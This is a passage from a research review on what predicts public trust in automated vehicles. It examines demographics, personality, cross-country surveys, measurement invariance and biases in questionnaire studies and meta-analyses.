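If women rated usefulness, social influence and enjoyment 0.3 standard deviations lower than men did, these beliefs would lower women's intention by 0.27, because Saravanos's coefficients for the three add up to 0.90. With the direct gap of 0.06, the total would be 0.33. A poll would show a clear difference between the sexes, but a regression that included the beliefs would show almost none for the same people.

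Saravanos's data could show whether women rated the cars lower, but the published model cannot, because it has no path from gender or age to any belief. Saravanos also lists −0.030 and −0.023 as total effects, but they exclude any effect that passes through the beliefs.

Other studies did test whether attitudes explain the difference, though for acceptance of automated vehicles rather than trust in them. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of pedestrians and automated lorries, cites work by Zhao and colleagues on people's intention to cross the road in front of an automated vehicle. The effects of age and gender became negligible once the model included attitude and trust. In a review of the research, *Acceptability and Acceptance of Connected Automated Vehicles*, Post, Veldstra and Ünal describe a study by Hohenberger and colleagues in which women expected less pleasure and more anxiety from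 automated driving than men did, which partly explained why women were less willing to use it.

The near-zero coefficients may instead result from overlap between the measures. In Saravanos's data, the scales for usefulness and intention overlapped almost completely, so holding usefulness constant comes close to holding intention itself constant. That leaves little for any background variable to explain. The coefficient for gender would therefore be small whether or not beliefs explain the gender difference, so its size alone is poor evidence that they do. The difference still matters in practice, because a robotaxi company would find fewer women than men willing to ride.

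### Education and income

The most detailed recent data come from the TBD National Center's 2026 survey of American adults, reported in Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*. People with a graduate degree were about three times as likely to feel comfortable in or around automated vehicles as people with no education beyond high school. People in richer households were also more comfortable. Comfort is not quite the same as trust, but responses to a statement about whether AI-powered transport is more reliable showed similar but smaller differences by education and income.

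Educated people, wealthy people and men are also more likely to have ridden in an automated vehicle. Among people with a graduate degree, 18.1% had done so, against 3.1% of those with some college education or an associate degree. The figures were 12.6% for the richest households and 3.4% for the poorest, and 10.2% for men and 4.1% for women. Of those who had ridden, 72% would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of those who had not. Even if riding accounted for all of that difference, the extra experience would add only about 8 points to graduates' comfort and 3 points to men's. The gap in comfort between the top and bottom education groups must be at least 16 points, because the top group's rate is about three times the bottom group's and the average of 24.7% lies between them. Riding is the best predictor of an individual's comfort, but too few people have ridden for it to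 explain most of the gaps between groups.

In the sample of young adults, the high-trust and low-trust groups differed little in household income (0.14 standard deviations) and almost not at all in education (0.01). The education result is weak evidence, because 87% of participants had completed two years of college or less.

### Why studies disagree about age

Findings are less consistent for age than for gender. Post and colleagues cite one study in which young people were more positive about automated vehicles and another in which older people were more interested in using them. Kaye and colleagues' meta-analysis found no pooled relationship between age and acceptance. Several features of the studies can produce mixed results like these.

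A study is less likely to detect a link between age and trust if its participants are close in age. Saravanos's sample ranged from 18 to 69, with a standard deviation of 13.6 years, while the standard deviation in Kaufman and colleagues' sample of young adults was 2.4 years. If age correlated with trust at −0.20 in the wider population, the correlation in a sample with that narrow a range would be about −0.04, which is too small to distinguish from zero even with 1,457 people. The young adults' trust did not differ significantly with age, but that result would have been likely whether or not age predicts trust in the wider population.

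Age may also matter mainly late in life. In the San Francisco poll, young and middle-aged people were more open to the cars than people over 65. Batur and Pendyala found that riding was most common among people aged 25 to 44 (12.8%) and least common among those 65 and older (1.1%). Because a correlation measures steady change with age, it understates a drop that comes late in life. A sample with nobody over 69 would also miss part of the drop.

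The way respondents were recruited may also have made age seem less important. Saravanos's data came from L3Pilot, which found its respondents through online panels. *Remotely seeing is believing*, an experiment on how people come to trust a machine they watch from a distance, cites a meta-analysis of 144 samples in which older people were slightly less accepting of technology, largely because they found it harder to use. Older people who answer online surveys have probably overcome that difficulty, so the panels would contain the older people least likely to differ from the young.

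The link between age and trust can reverse with the type of vehicle. In *Wait or cross?*, younger pedestrians trusted the safety of conventional lorries more than older pedestrians did, but older pedestrians had more trust in the safety of automated lorries. The paper's explanation is that people with more experience of traffic see how automation could make lorries safer. The wording of the question also matters. Post and colleagues cite a study by Regan and colleagues in which younger people trusted automated vehicles more than older people did but also had more concerns about how the vehicles would perform.

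Older people's reluctance does not seem to come from a general lack of trust. Bailey and Leon pooled 38 data sets on trust in general in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of age-related differences in trust* and found that older adults were more trusting than young ones by 0.22 standard deviations. The difference was larger when the signs of trustworthiness were neutral (0.31) or negative (0.33) than when they were positive (0.15, not significant). *Remotely seeing is believing* cites an experiment with a similar pattern in automated vehicles, in which age had no overall effect on trust but older adults, if anything, kept more of it after the automation failed. If that holds on the road, older drivers might be slower to try a Level 3 car and also slower to lose trust in a bad one.

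### Older and disabled people

Researchers know least about the people who might gain most from a car that needs no driver. L3Pilot excluded anyone who almost never drove, which makes sense for a Level 3 car but leaves out people whose eyesight or health keeps them from driving. By early 2026, 1.1% of over-65s had ridden in a driverless car, so a random national sample of 1,000 people that age would include about 11 riders.

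Disabled people appear even less often in this research. Kaufman and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bennett, Vijaygopal and Kottasz, who used disabled people's anxiety, sense of control over events and views of technology to model their attitudes to adopting the cars, which is a measure of acceptance rather than trust. Post and colleagues included people with physical disabilities in their discussion groups in four European countries, but counted them together with cyclists and pedestrians, 21 people in all. For someone who cannot drive, the alternative to a robotaxi may be a lift from a relative or no journey at all, so trust could affect use quite differently than it does in samples of drivers.

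### Predicting trust from 130 answers

Kaufman and colleagues studied which personal characteristics best predict trust by giving a model nearly all of them. They recruited mainly through a study pool that gives students course credit. The 1,457 participants were aged 18 to 35, with an average age of 20.7, and 74% were women. They answered questions about their background, personality, driving, knowledge of technology and expectations of automated vehicles.

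The researchers measured trust with ten statements such as "I would trust an autonomous vehicle". They split the sample at the middle of the scale, which put 44.5% in the high-trust group, and trained seven kinds of model to predict which group each person was in. They trained each model on four-fifths of the people, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until everyone had been in a test group. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was the most accurate at 85.8%. Logistic regression, a simpler model, reached 84.0%, so complicated interactions between characteristics added little. The researchers seem to have used the whole sample's trust scores to choose the 130 predictors before testing, which would make the reported accuracy slightly higher than it would be among new people.

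The researchers then applied SHAP, a technique from game theory that measures how much each answer contributed to a prediction. The overall balance of risks and benefits contributed most. Next came the beliefs that the cars would reduce accidents, be easy to use and make driving more fun, followed by worry about giving up control. Twelve of the top 20 predictors were beliefs about risks or benefits. Having ridden in an automated vehicle came 20th. When they removed the risk and benefit beliefs, gender rose to 13th place and the general need for control to 14th, but no question about driving style or anxious thoughts at the wheel made the top 20.

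Some of the questions about character are similar to questions about the car. The table shows the difference between the high-trust and low-trust groups on each question, in standard deviations.

| General characteristic | Gap | Belief about the cars | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for control | −0.13 | Worry about giving up control | −0.74 |
| Willingness to take risks | 0.16 | Overall balance of benefit over risk | 1.66 |
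| Anxiety as a passenger | −0.17 | Worry about system failure | −0.56 |
| Being good with technology | 0.23 | Expecting the car to be easy to use | 1.14 |

A general trait can affect trust only through what a person thinks of the particular car, so we would expect it to predict trust less well than views on the car's risks and benefits. The comparison also favored those views because they overlapped with the trust score, while the personality questions did not. The score included the statements that the car would be dangerous to the respondent and that using it would be a good idea, which someone who sees "all risk, no benefit" has more or less answered already.

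Ayoub and colleagues reached a similar result earlier with a different algorithm. In their survey, general ratings of risk and benefit were the strongest predictors of answers to a single question about trust. Kaufman and colleagues recommended repeating the larger study among older adults and outside the United States, but no team appears to have done so. Age and education could vary more in an older sample and might rank higher as predictors.

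### Personality and readiness to trust

Studies of the "Big Five" personality traits disagree even on whether a given trait goes with higher or lower trust. The table compares Kaufman and colleagues' results with those of three earlier studies of trust in automation or AI, as summarized in their paper. A dash means that the summary gives no result.

| Trait | Ferronato and Bashir | Böckle and colleagues | Chien and colleagues | Kaufman and colleagues |
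|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extroversion | Less trust | More trust | – | More trust (0.15) |
| Agreeableness | More trust | More trust | More trust | Not significant (0.09) |
| Conscientiousness | More trust | – | More trust | Less trust (−0.15) |
| Openness | More trust | No link | – | Not significant (−0.08) |
| Neuroticism | – | – | – | Less trust (−0.17) |

Kaufman's questionnaire measured each trait with only two questions, and such short scales make any link look weaker than it is. But even if the reliability of a trait score were as low as 0.5, correcting for it would raise the largest gap only from 0.17 to about 0.24. *A Meta-Analysis of Human Personality* (Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies of people's acceptance of robots and found that the link with personality varied greatly by trait, task, region and the age and gender mix of the sample. When true effects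 are this small, studies of ordinary size will often find effects with opposite signs.

General openness to technology predicts trust better. The high-trust group scored 0.65 standard deviations higher on being quick to adopt new technology and 0.55 higher on enjoying learning about it. A general readiness to trust automation also seems fairly stable. In *TRUCE-AV* (2025), people rated this tendency at 3.24 before a test drive in an automated vehicle and 3.37 afterwards, which is not a significant change. With about two dozen people in the comparison, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate change.

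The evidence is mixed on whether a desire for control predicts trust. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with a stronger desire for control trusted automated vehicles more, but in their own data such people trusted them slightly less. Three in four Americans want to be able to take over if something goes wrong, and Batur and Pendyala found this equally common among people who had ridden in an automated vehicle and people who had not. A wish this common can hardly distinguish people who trust the cars from those who don't. Riders were, however, about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable, so a person can apparently trust the car and still want to be able to overrule it.

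## Do the findings hold across countries and levels of automation?

Countries can differ both in how much people trust self-driving cars on average and in how strongly factors such as perceived safety predict that trust. For example, Indians could trust the cars much more than Germans do, yet an extra point of perceived safety could go with the same amount of extra trust in both countries. Researchers can compare average trust with a single poll question. To compare predictors, they have to measure several beliefs with the same questionnaire in each country and analyse each country separately, which they have rarely done.

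### How much trust differs between countries

Few international polls ask about trust itself. In YouGov's November 2026 poll, *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Not all of that unease is distrust of the vehicle. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that Britons fear job losses most, and a person can worry about taxi drivers' jobs while trusting the car to drive well. When YouGov asked 1,000 British adults how much they would trust a driverless taxi, 35% answered "not very much" and 44% "not at all".

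In the United States, 71% of adults would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. adults say they would be uncomfortable riding* (2026). The British and American polls used different questions, so the two-point gap between them does not show which country is warier.

The most direct comparison of trust comes from the 2024 survey Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence. Respondents said whether they trusted self-driving cars a great deal, a lot, a little or not at all. The figures below are second-hand, taken from Nana Bianca's web page *Which Countries Trust Self-Driving Cars the Most?*

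| Country | A great deal or a lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| India | 51% | 35% | 14% |
| Indonesia | 29% | 54% | 16% |
| Germany | 19% | 40% | 41% |
| United States | 19% | 30% | 51% |
| United Kingdom | 14% | 34% | 52% |
| Japan | 14% | 65% | 21% |

Japan and the United Kingdom tie for the smallest share of people with a lot of trust, but the share with no trust at all is 31 percentage points lower in Japan. Depending on the measure, Japan therefore looks like either one of the most distrustful countries or a fairly relaxed one. Japanese respondents may trust the cars moderately, or they may prefer mild answers to any question. The table doesn't show which explanation is right.

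China's high trust also needs careful interpretation. *Survey reveals smart mobility trust gap* (2026), a China Daily article, describes research by Economist Enterprise, supported by the brake maker Brembo, in which 94% of Chinese road users felt safe in their everyday travel. That figure does not measure trust in self-driving cars. The article also reports an 80-point gap between road users' confidence and industry professionals' assessment of safety. Sun and colleagues found a gap in the same direction for trust in self-driving cars, but the size of the 80-point gap means little because it compares a feeling about one's own travel with a judgement about the whole system.

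### Why the ranking of countries changes between surveys

The L3Pilot survey of 17 countries measured drivers' intention to use a Level 3 car, not their trust in it. In *Profiling the Enthusiastic, Neutral, and Sceptical Users of Conditionally Automated Cars*, Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues (2022) averaged each driver's answers to two statements, one about intending to use such a car and one about planning to buy one. They called drivers who averaged 4 or more out of 5 enthusiasts, and those who averaged 2 or less sceptics. The share of enthusiasts was highest in India (84%), Turkey (76%) and Indonesia (74%), and lowest in Sweden (23%), Germany (18%) and Finland (13%).

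Countries ranked very differently in a poll about safety. Respondents to the 2021 World Risk Poll were asked whether they would feel safe in a car without a human driver. The poll covered 125,000 people in 121 countries, according to TimesLIVE's *New global survey shows growing distrust of self-driving cars* (2022). Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe* reports that 65% would not feel safe and 27% would. Sweden, near the bottom for enthusiasm in L3Pilot, had one of the highest shares of people who would feel safe (40%). In Indonesia, near the top in L3Pilot, 86% would not feel safe.

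Several differences between the surveys could explain the reversal:

- **The car.** L3Pilot described a car with a steering wheel and a driver who takes over on request. The World Risk Poll described a car with no human driver.
- **The people.** L3Pilot surveyed only regular drivers from online panels. The World Risk Poll also reached people without internet access, who were about 10 points less likely to feel safe than internet users with the same education. Online drivers in Indonesia probably differ more from their neighbours than online drivers in Sweden do, though a gap of 10 points is far too small to explain the whole reversal.
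- **The question.** A person can want a machine's help and still be afraid of it. In a survey of eight countries described below, drivers who found traffic stressful were more willing to use a Level 3 car in five of them. In the World Risk Poll, people who were very worried about road crashes were less likely to feel safe in a driverless car (24%) than people who were not worried (30%).
- **The date.** Drivers in India and Indonesia answered L3Pilot's questions in March and April 2020, and drivers in Sweden, Germany and Finland a year earlier.

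The reversal also weakens a common claim that people in poorer countries accept automated vehicles more readily. Nordhoff (2020), in *User Acceptance of Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, found this pattern in an online survey, and the L3Pilot percentages fit it, although the text of the L3Pilot paper states the opposite. In the World Risk Poll, however, Denmark had the highest share of people who would feel safe, at about 45%, and the countries with the lowest shares included Zambia, Indonesia and the Philippines.

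Even large differences between countries can leave most of the variation inside them. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed surveys from 29 countries and found that 57% of adults were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in the attitudes they studied, which also included views on robotic surgery and jobs. This share is the intraclass correlation (ICC). For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers usually calculate it as

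ICC = σ² / (σ² + 3.29)

where σ is the standard deviation between countries on the log-odds scale. An ICC of 0.06 gives a σ of about 0.46. If 57% of people are uncomfortable in a typical country, about 95% of countries would then lie between 35% and 77%. Knowing someone's country is little help in guessing that person's view, but it matters a lot to a company choosing where to launch a robotaxi service.

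One unusual country can also produce much of the variation. Öztürk, Lehtonen and colleagues, in *Cross-country differences in willingness to use conditionally automated driving systems*, surveyed 7,896 drivers in eight countries about Level 3 cars. Country accounted for 14% of the variation in willingness to use them, after adjusting for age and gender. Without China, the share calculated from the published averages and standard deviations is only about 6%.

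### Whether a question measures the same thing everywhere

Comparing countries requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same attitude give the same answers wherever they live. Statisticians test for it by describing each answer with an equation:

answer = starting point + loading × trust + error

The starting point is the typical answer of someone with average trust, and the loading is how much the answer changes when trust rises by one unit.

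Suppose a questionnaire contains the statement "I would trust a self-driving car", and a translator chooses a milder verb, closer to "accept". The starting point is 3.0 and the loading 0.8 in the original language, compared with 3.5 and 0.4 in the translation. If two countries were both at the zero point of the underlying trust scale, their average answers would be 3.0 and 3.5, and a poll would show a difference in trust that does not exist.

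The lower loading causes a separate error. If one more unit of perceived safety raises trust by 0.5 in both countries, answers to the trust questions rise by 0.4 in the first country and 0.2 in the second. Perceived safety would then seem to matter half as much in the second country, even though its effect on trust is the same in both.

Researchers test for invariance in three steps, each stricter than the one before.

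| Kind of invariance | What must match between countries | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements belong to which scale | Whether the scale has the same structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly factors predict one another |
| Scalar | The starting points as well | Average scores |

Öztürk and colleagues' data show why these tests matter. The study used three statements to measure willingness to use a Level 3 car, and people's answers to them were much less consistent with one another in China than in seven other countries. Cronbach's alpha was 0.54 in China and between 0.90 and 0.95 elsewhere, which corresponds to an average correlation between the statements of about 0.28 in China and at least 0.75 elsewhere.

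The low alpha does not prove that Chinese drivers understood the statements differently. Nearly all of them agreed with every statement (the average was 4.29 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.49), which left little variation for the statements to share. Still, the low alpha makes it risky to assume that a given score means the same in China as in Germany. Even equal alphas would not show that it does, because a scale can be equally consistent in two countries while people with the same attitude score differently.

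### Whether the same factors predict acceptance in each country

Öztürk and colleagues analysed each of their eight countries separately to check whether a predictor of acceptance in one country also worked in the others. Their predictors did not include trust. The table gives standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations willingness changes when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. Technology affinity is a person's tendency to try new technology early. A dash marks a result that did not meet the researchers' strict cut-off for significance (p < 0.001).

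| Country | Average willingness, 1 to 5 | Technology affinity | Age | Being a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.82 | 0.36 | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| United States | 2.85 | 0.47 | −0.40 | −0.18 |
| Germany | 2.98 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.17 |
| Sweden | 3.09 | 0.38 | −0.33 | −0.16 |
| Greece | 3.47 | 0.28 | – | – |
| Poland | 3.51 | 0.33 | −0.12 | – |
| Japan | 3.54 | 0.33 | – | – |
| China | 4.29 | 0.56 | – | – |

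Technology affinity predicted willingness in all eight countries, but its coefficient was twice as large in China as in Greece. Age and gender predicted willingness in only some countries. The four countries with a gender gap also had the lowest average willingness. In China almost every driver was willing, so there was little variation for age and gender to explain. That explanation does not fit Greece and Japan, where answers varied much more.

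In the L3Pilot survey, women in China, India and Turkey were more likely than men to be enthusiasts. The common finding that men are keener on self-driving cars may therefore hold mainly in North America and parts of Europe.

Measurement error complicates even this comparison. The simple correlation between technology affinity and willingness was about the same in China (0.56) as in the United States (0.57). But both scales were less reliable in China, and correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to about 0.90 there and 0.62 in the United States. I would not take 0.90 literally, because such a large correction magnifies any error in the reliability estimates. Still, two countries can have the same published correlation and quite different underlying relationships.

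### Why a pooled model does not test replication

Saravanos estimated a model of intention to use Level 3 cars on the combined sample from all 17 L3Pilot countries, and cautions that the estimates do not show that the model works identically in each country.

A pooled model can mislead by averaging out real differences between countries. In the eight-country survey, the age coefficients, including the non-significant ones, average about −0.19. That is half the American value and much too strong for Greece or China.

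Pooling countries can also create a correlation that does not exist within any of them. Suppose usefulness and intention are unrelated within each of two countries, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The average on both scales is 2.8 in one country and 4.3 in the other. Pooling equal-sized samples from the two produces a correlation of 0.36, only because people in the second country score higher on both scales. A difference of this size is realistic, since British and Chinese drivers were 1.5 points apart in willingness to use a Level 3 car.

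To test whether the findings replicate, researchers could estimate the model separately in each of the 17 countries and compare the coefficients. The sample includes at least 1,003 drivers from each country, enough to estimate a correlation with a standard error of about 0.03, so a difference of 0.1 or more between two countries would usually be detectable. The L3Pilot data are public, so this would not require a new survey. Researchers would first need to test for metric invariance, meaning that the survey questions relate to the underlying attitudes equally strongly in every country.

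### Whether predictors of trust replicate

There is less multi-country evidence on what predicts trust than on what predicts acceptance. Yin and colleagues asked the same questions in Newcastle and Toronto and found that trust was more closely linked to vehicle safety than to personal safety in both cities. These cities are both wealthy and mostly English-speaking, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the finding holds in other countries.

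Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *User acceptance of AI in transport*, analysed a larger data set that can be roughly compared with Sun and colleagues' Chinese samples. It covers 9,339 drivers in nine countries, surveyed in February 2021. Respondents read a description of a Level 3 car, as in Sun's survey.

| Correlation with trust | Nine countries | Chinese non-professionals | Chinese professionals |
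|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Social influence | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The link between usefulness and trust is similar in the two studies. Social influence is linked much less strongly to trust in the nine-country data, but the scales differ too much to treat this as a cultural difference. Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues kept two statements about social influence, one about gaining status and prestige and one about being proud to own the car. Neither is about whether friends and family would approve, which is what social influence usually means.

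Their trust scale is also unusual. The researchers kept only two of the questionnaire's four trust statements for the model, both negative, one about being suspicious of the cars and the other about feeling hesitant to use them. They dropped "I would trust conditionally automated cars". If distrust is partly separate from trust, as some analyses of the Jian scale suggest, these correlations describe a lack of distrust.

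The national samples also differed in age. Only 15% of the Chinese respondents were 50 or older, compared with 41% of the Germans, so differences between countries in this survey may partly be differences between generations.

### What changes with region, age group and ownership

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their model of acceptance changed between groups of studies. They split their 36 studies by region (Europe, Asia and America), by level of automation (full and partial) and by age (young and middle-aged). Trust stayed first in every group, but the other factors were less stable, as Zhang and colleagues report:

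| Factor | Significant in | Not significant in |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | America, full automation, middle-aged | Europe, Asia, partial automation, young |
| Ease of use | Europe, Asia, partial automation, young | America, full automation, middle-aged |

The two rows show opposite patterns, which suggests that the splits by region, level of automation and age group may have divided the studies in much the same way. If most of the American studies asked middle-aged people about fully automated cars, for example, the same difference would appear in all three splits. Separating the three explanations would require comparing studies that differ in only one of these features. But with three regions, two levels of automation and two age groups, there are 12 combinations, and 36 studies would average only three per combination.

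Groups on opposite sides of the table may also have nearly the same effects. For example, with a standard error of 0.08, a coefficient of −0.17 is significant at the 5% level and one of −0.14 is not. With perhaps a dozen studies per region, a direct comparison of coefficients would detect only large differences. Trust consistently ranks first, and this is stronger evidence than the pattern for risk, although it too depends on the assumption that trust influences usefulness and not the reverse.

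Saravanos tested age as a moderator in the L3Pilot data and found that it made very little difference. The coefficient of social influence on intention to use was 0.33 and would fall to about 0.31 for a driver one standard deviation older than average. Usefulness and enjoyment mattered slightly more to older drivers. Gender and experience with driver assistance did not change the effect of any belief. The analysis did not include perceived risk, so it cannot confirm or refute Zhang's finding about middle-aged people.

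Gopinath and Narayanamurthy found that several of the links between their factors and intention to use depended on culture, level of automation and vehicle ownership. They had 65 studies, more than Zhang, but splitting these in two by culture, by ownership and by level would leave about eight studies in each combination. Ownership is an especially useful moderator because most surveys cover private cars, not robotaxis.

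### What changes with the level of automation

If ease of use matters little to passengers, it should become less important as automation increases. Zhang's results for full automation fit this, and so do those of *Promoting Sustainable Transportation* (2024), which surveyed 392 vehicle owners in 11 Chinese cities. It found that ease of use became less important for acceptance, and trust more important, as AI took over more of the driving.

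In the Chinese survey, once AI did some of the driving, owners who understood AI better trusted the car more, and owners who feared AI trusted the car less. The strength of both effects varied with the level of automation. Trust in a fully manual car rested on mechanical reliability, which makes it awkward to compare with trust in an automated one. Trusting an ordinary car's brakes differs from trusting software to decide when to brake, even if the questionnaire statements look alike.

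The sample is small for comparing levels of automation. If each owner rated only one level and the sample were split equally between two levels, their correlations would have to differ by roughly 0.13 to 0.20 for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing more than two levels would require even larger differences.

Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues found a smaller role for trust at Level 3. Usefulness was the strongest predictor of intention to use, trust came second, and the researchers describe its influence as small. This seems to conflict with Zhang's finding that trust comes first at every level. The conflict may come from the models, for three reasons:

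- Zhang's model had four predictors, while the Level 3 model also included social influence, enjoyment and available support, which may overlap with trust.
- One of the two usefulness statements in the Level 3 model was that the car would help the respondent arrive more safely. Some of what Zhang would have counted as trust or low risk may therefore have counted as usefulness.
- The trust scale contained only suspicion and hesitation.

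The level of automation itself could also matter. In the same survey, 71% of drivers wanted to stay engaged in the driving to respond to the car's requests. People who plan to keep watching need less trust than people who plan to read or sleep, so trust may have less influence on whether they use the car. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to read about a Level 3 or a Level 4 vehicle and ask everyone the same questions.

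### Regions with little evidence

Africa is almost absent from this research. South Africa is the only African country in the L3Pilot survey and in the 29-country comparison by Bautista and colleagues. The eight-country and nine-country surveys of Level 3 cars include no African countries. None of Zhang's regional groups covers Africa or Australia.

Latin America is not much better covered. Brazil is the only Latin American country in the L3Pilot data, and neither Bautista's comparison nor the eight-country survey includes any. Turkey and Israel are the only Middle Eastern countries in these surveys, although in another survey the United Arab Emirates had one of the highest shares of people who would feel safe in a driverless car (44%).

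Opinion polls cover more countries. The World Risk Poll found that 87% of people in Gabon and 86% in Zambia and Paraguay would not feel safe in a self-driving car. In Afghanistan, 54% of men and 34% of women would feel safe, a gap that Lloyd's Register Foundation links to restrictions that keep many women from driving alone. The 2024 survey of trust covered Kenya, Mexico, Argentina and Chile. But a poll with one question about self-driving cars cannot show whether perceived safety, usefulness or other people's opinions predict trust in these countries.

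## Do the findings hold across study designs and over time?

Most research on trust in self-driving cars relies on questionnaires that people filled in once, about a car they had to imagine. Kaye and colleagues found that 31 of the 35 articles on acceptance they reviewed used self-reports, and they called for studies of people who had experienced the vehicles on closed tracks or open roads. Wiefel tested whether results for intention to use varied with a study's method, its location, the level of automation and the type of ownership, and almost all of these made a difference. A factor may therefore look strong or weak partly because of how researchers studied it.

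### Comparing correlations with group differences

Schaefer and colleagues pooled both correlations and group comparisons in their meta-analysis of trust in automation. To see how far the two kinds of result agree, each correlation r can be converted into a difference d between two groups:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

For automation-related factors, d = 0.82 / √(1 − 0.168) = 0.90.

| Factors | Pooled correlation | Converted to a difference | Difference found in group comparisons |
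|---|---|---|---|
| Automation-related | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Human-related | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| All | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

The formula assumes that trust rises in a straight line with the factor and varies equally at every level of it. Under those assumptions, d is the difference in average trust between people one standard deviation above average on the factor and people one standard deviation below, divided by the spread of trust among people at the same level. The difference is 2r and the spread is √(1 − r²).

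Few experiments compare conditions exactly two standard deviations apart. If the conditions were only 1.2 standard deviations apart, the predicted difference would fall from 0.90 to 0.53, which is what the group comparisons found. The two designs may therefore give different results only because the changes experimenters made to the machine were smaller than the differences in how survey respondents view machines.

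That explanation doesn't work for human-related factors. Groups would have to be three standard deviations apart to produce a difference of 0.49, and few groups of people differ that much. The group comparisons and the correlational studies probably covered different human factors.

Any bias in the correlation also carries through the formula. If some people rated a machine as reliable because they already trusted it, both the 0.41 and the 0.90 overestimate the effect of reliability on trust.

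### The same factor in surveys, simulators and real rides

The table compares results from different study designs on trust and four factors. A dash means that none of the studies covered so far tested the factor with that design.

| Factor | Questionnaires | Experiments with texts, videos or simulators | Real rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Perceived safety risk correlates with trust at −0.69 among ordinary Chinese drivers | Errors in a filmed drive lowered trust by about 1.8 points on a scale from 1 to 7 | Abrupt manoeuvres lowered passengers' trust, usually only briefly |
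| Data privacy | No separate link among ordinary drivers once safety worries are held constant | News of a data leak cut ordinary drivers' trust by more than half the scale | – |
| Experience | Riders trust the cars far more than non-riders do | – | Trust rose by 0.74 points out of 7 after a first ride |
| Human-like features | Moderate positive correlation, for AI agents in general | Average effect near zero in vehicles | – |

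Danger lowers trust across study designs, but the findings on privacy differ. A survey can detect a factor's effect only if respondents already differ on that factor, so privacy can look unimportant in a survey and still matter a great deal after a scandal. Human-like features show the opposite pattern.

Simulator participants cannot be hurt in a crash, so they lack the vulnerability that Lee and See's definition of trust requires. Passengers in a real robotaxi are vulnerable, but researchers cannot ethically make the car fail to detect a pedestrian. Most evidence about serious failures therefore comes from simulators and videos, while evidence about riding in real cars comes from cars that drove well.

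### How one questionnaire can create a correlation

Common-method bias can make unrelated attitudes correlate when one questionnaire measures both. For example, even if perceived usefulness and trust were unrelated, respondents who tend to agree with any statement or are in a good mood would rate both slightly higher, and gloomier respondents would rate both lower. The two ratings would then correlate across the sample.

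The size of the bias depends on how much of the variation in the answers comes from such habits. If they account for 20% of the variation in each scale, two unrelated attitudes will correlate at 0.20. Random error lowers correlations, however, so weak relationships look stronger than they are and strong ones look weaker. If the attitude itself accounts for 60% of the variation in each scale, habits for 20% and random error for 20%, a true correlation of 0.80 would appear as 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.20 = 0.68.

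Many researchers check for common method bias with Harman's single-factor test. They put every statement in the questionnaire into one factor analysis and conclude that the bias is not serious if the first factor explains less than 50% of the variation. In Sun and colleagues' survey of Chinese drivers, it explained 45.8%.

A questionnaire can pass this test and still have severe bias. Take one with five scales of four statements each. Statements in the same scale correlate at 0.7, and statements in different scales correlate at b, entirely because of bias. The first factor's share of the variation is

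(1 + 3 × 0.7 + 16b) / 20

This reaches 50% only when b is 0.43. At that value, the scale averages correlate at 0.56, although the attitudes behind them are unrelated. For comparison, Wiefel's pooled correlation between trust and intention to use is 0.52. The test can also raise a false alarm, because closely related attitudes produce a large first factor too.

Study design offers better protection. Researchers can ask about cause and effect on different days, or include a question that should be unrelated to everything else and see how strongly it correlates with the other answers. The best option is to measure cause and effect from different sources, such as a questionnaire for trust and ride records for use. Experiments avoid much of the problem because the researcher sets the supposed cause.

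### Studies that never reach a journal

Studies with weak results tend to stay unpublished, and this publication bias affects small studies most. If the true correlation between a factor and trust were 0.30 and every team surveyed 50 people, only about 56% of teams would find a correlation of about 0.28 or more, the level needed for statistical significance. If journals published only those results, the published average would be about 0.39. With 1,000 people per study, nearly every result would be significant and the average would stay at 0.30.

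Reviewers look for the bias with a funnel plot, which shows each study as a dot, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Large studies sit close together at the top and small ones spread out at the bottom, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with weak results are missing, one bottom corner is empty. A common rule is to use the plot only with ten or more studies. Wiefel's averages for trust (14 results) and perceived safety (12) would just meet that minimum.

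A funnel plot can be lopsided for reasons other than publication bias. In this field, the small studies are often simulator experiments and the large ones online surveys, so the plot would also be lopsided if the two designs produced different results.

The abstracts of the acceptance meta-analyses by Wiefel, by Kaye and colleagues, and by Gopinath and Narayanamurthy mention no check for publication bias, and neither does the abstract of Schaefer and colleagues' meta-analysis of trust. The teams may have run checks that their abstracts leave out. Wiefel reduced the risk of this bias by including theses and unpublished work.

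Publication bias is probably a smaller problem for the pooled surveys than for the experiments. Wiefel's eight results on knowledge covered about 870 people each on average, and at that size even a correlation of 0.07 is significant. Survey researchers also measure many factors at once, so they can publish even if some factors show no significant effect. An experiment with 15 people in each of two groups needs a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations to reach significance. Many of the simulator studies of explanations and voices were not much larger, so their published effects are more likely to be too high.

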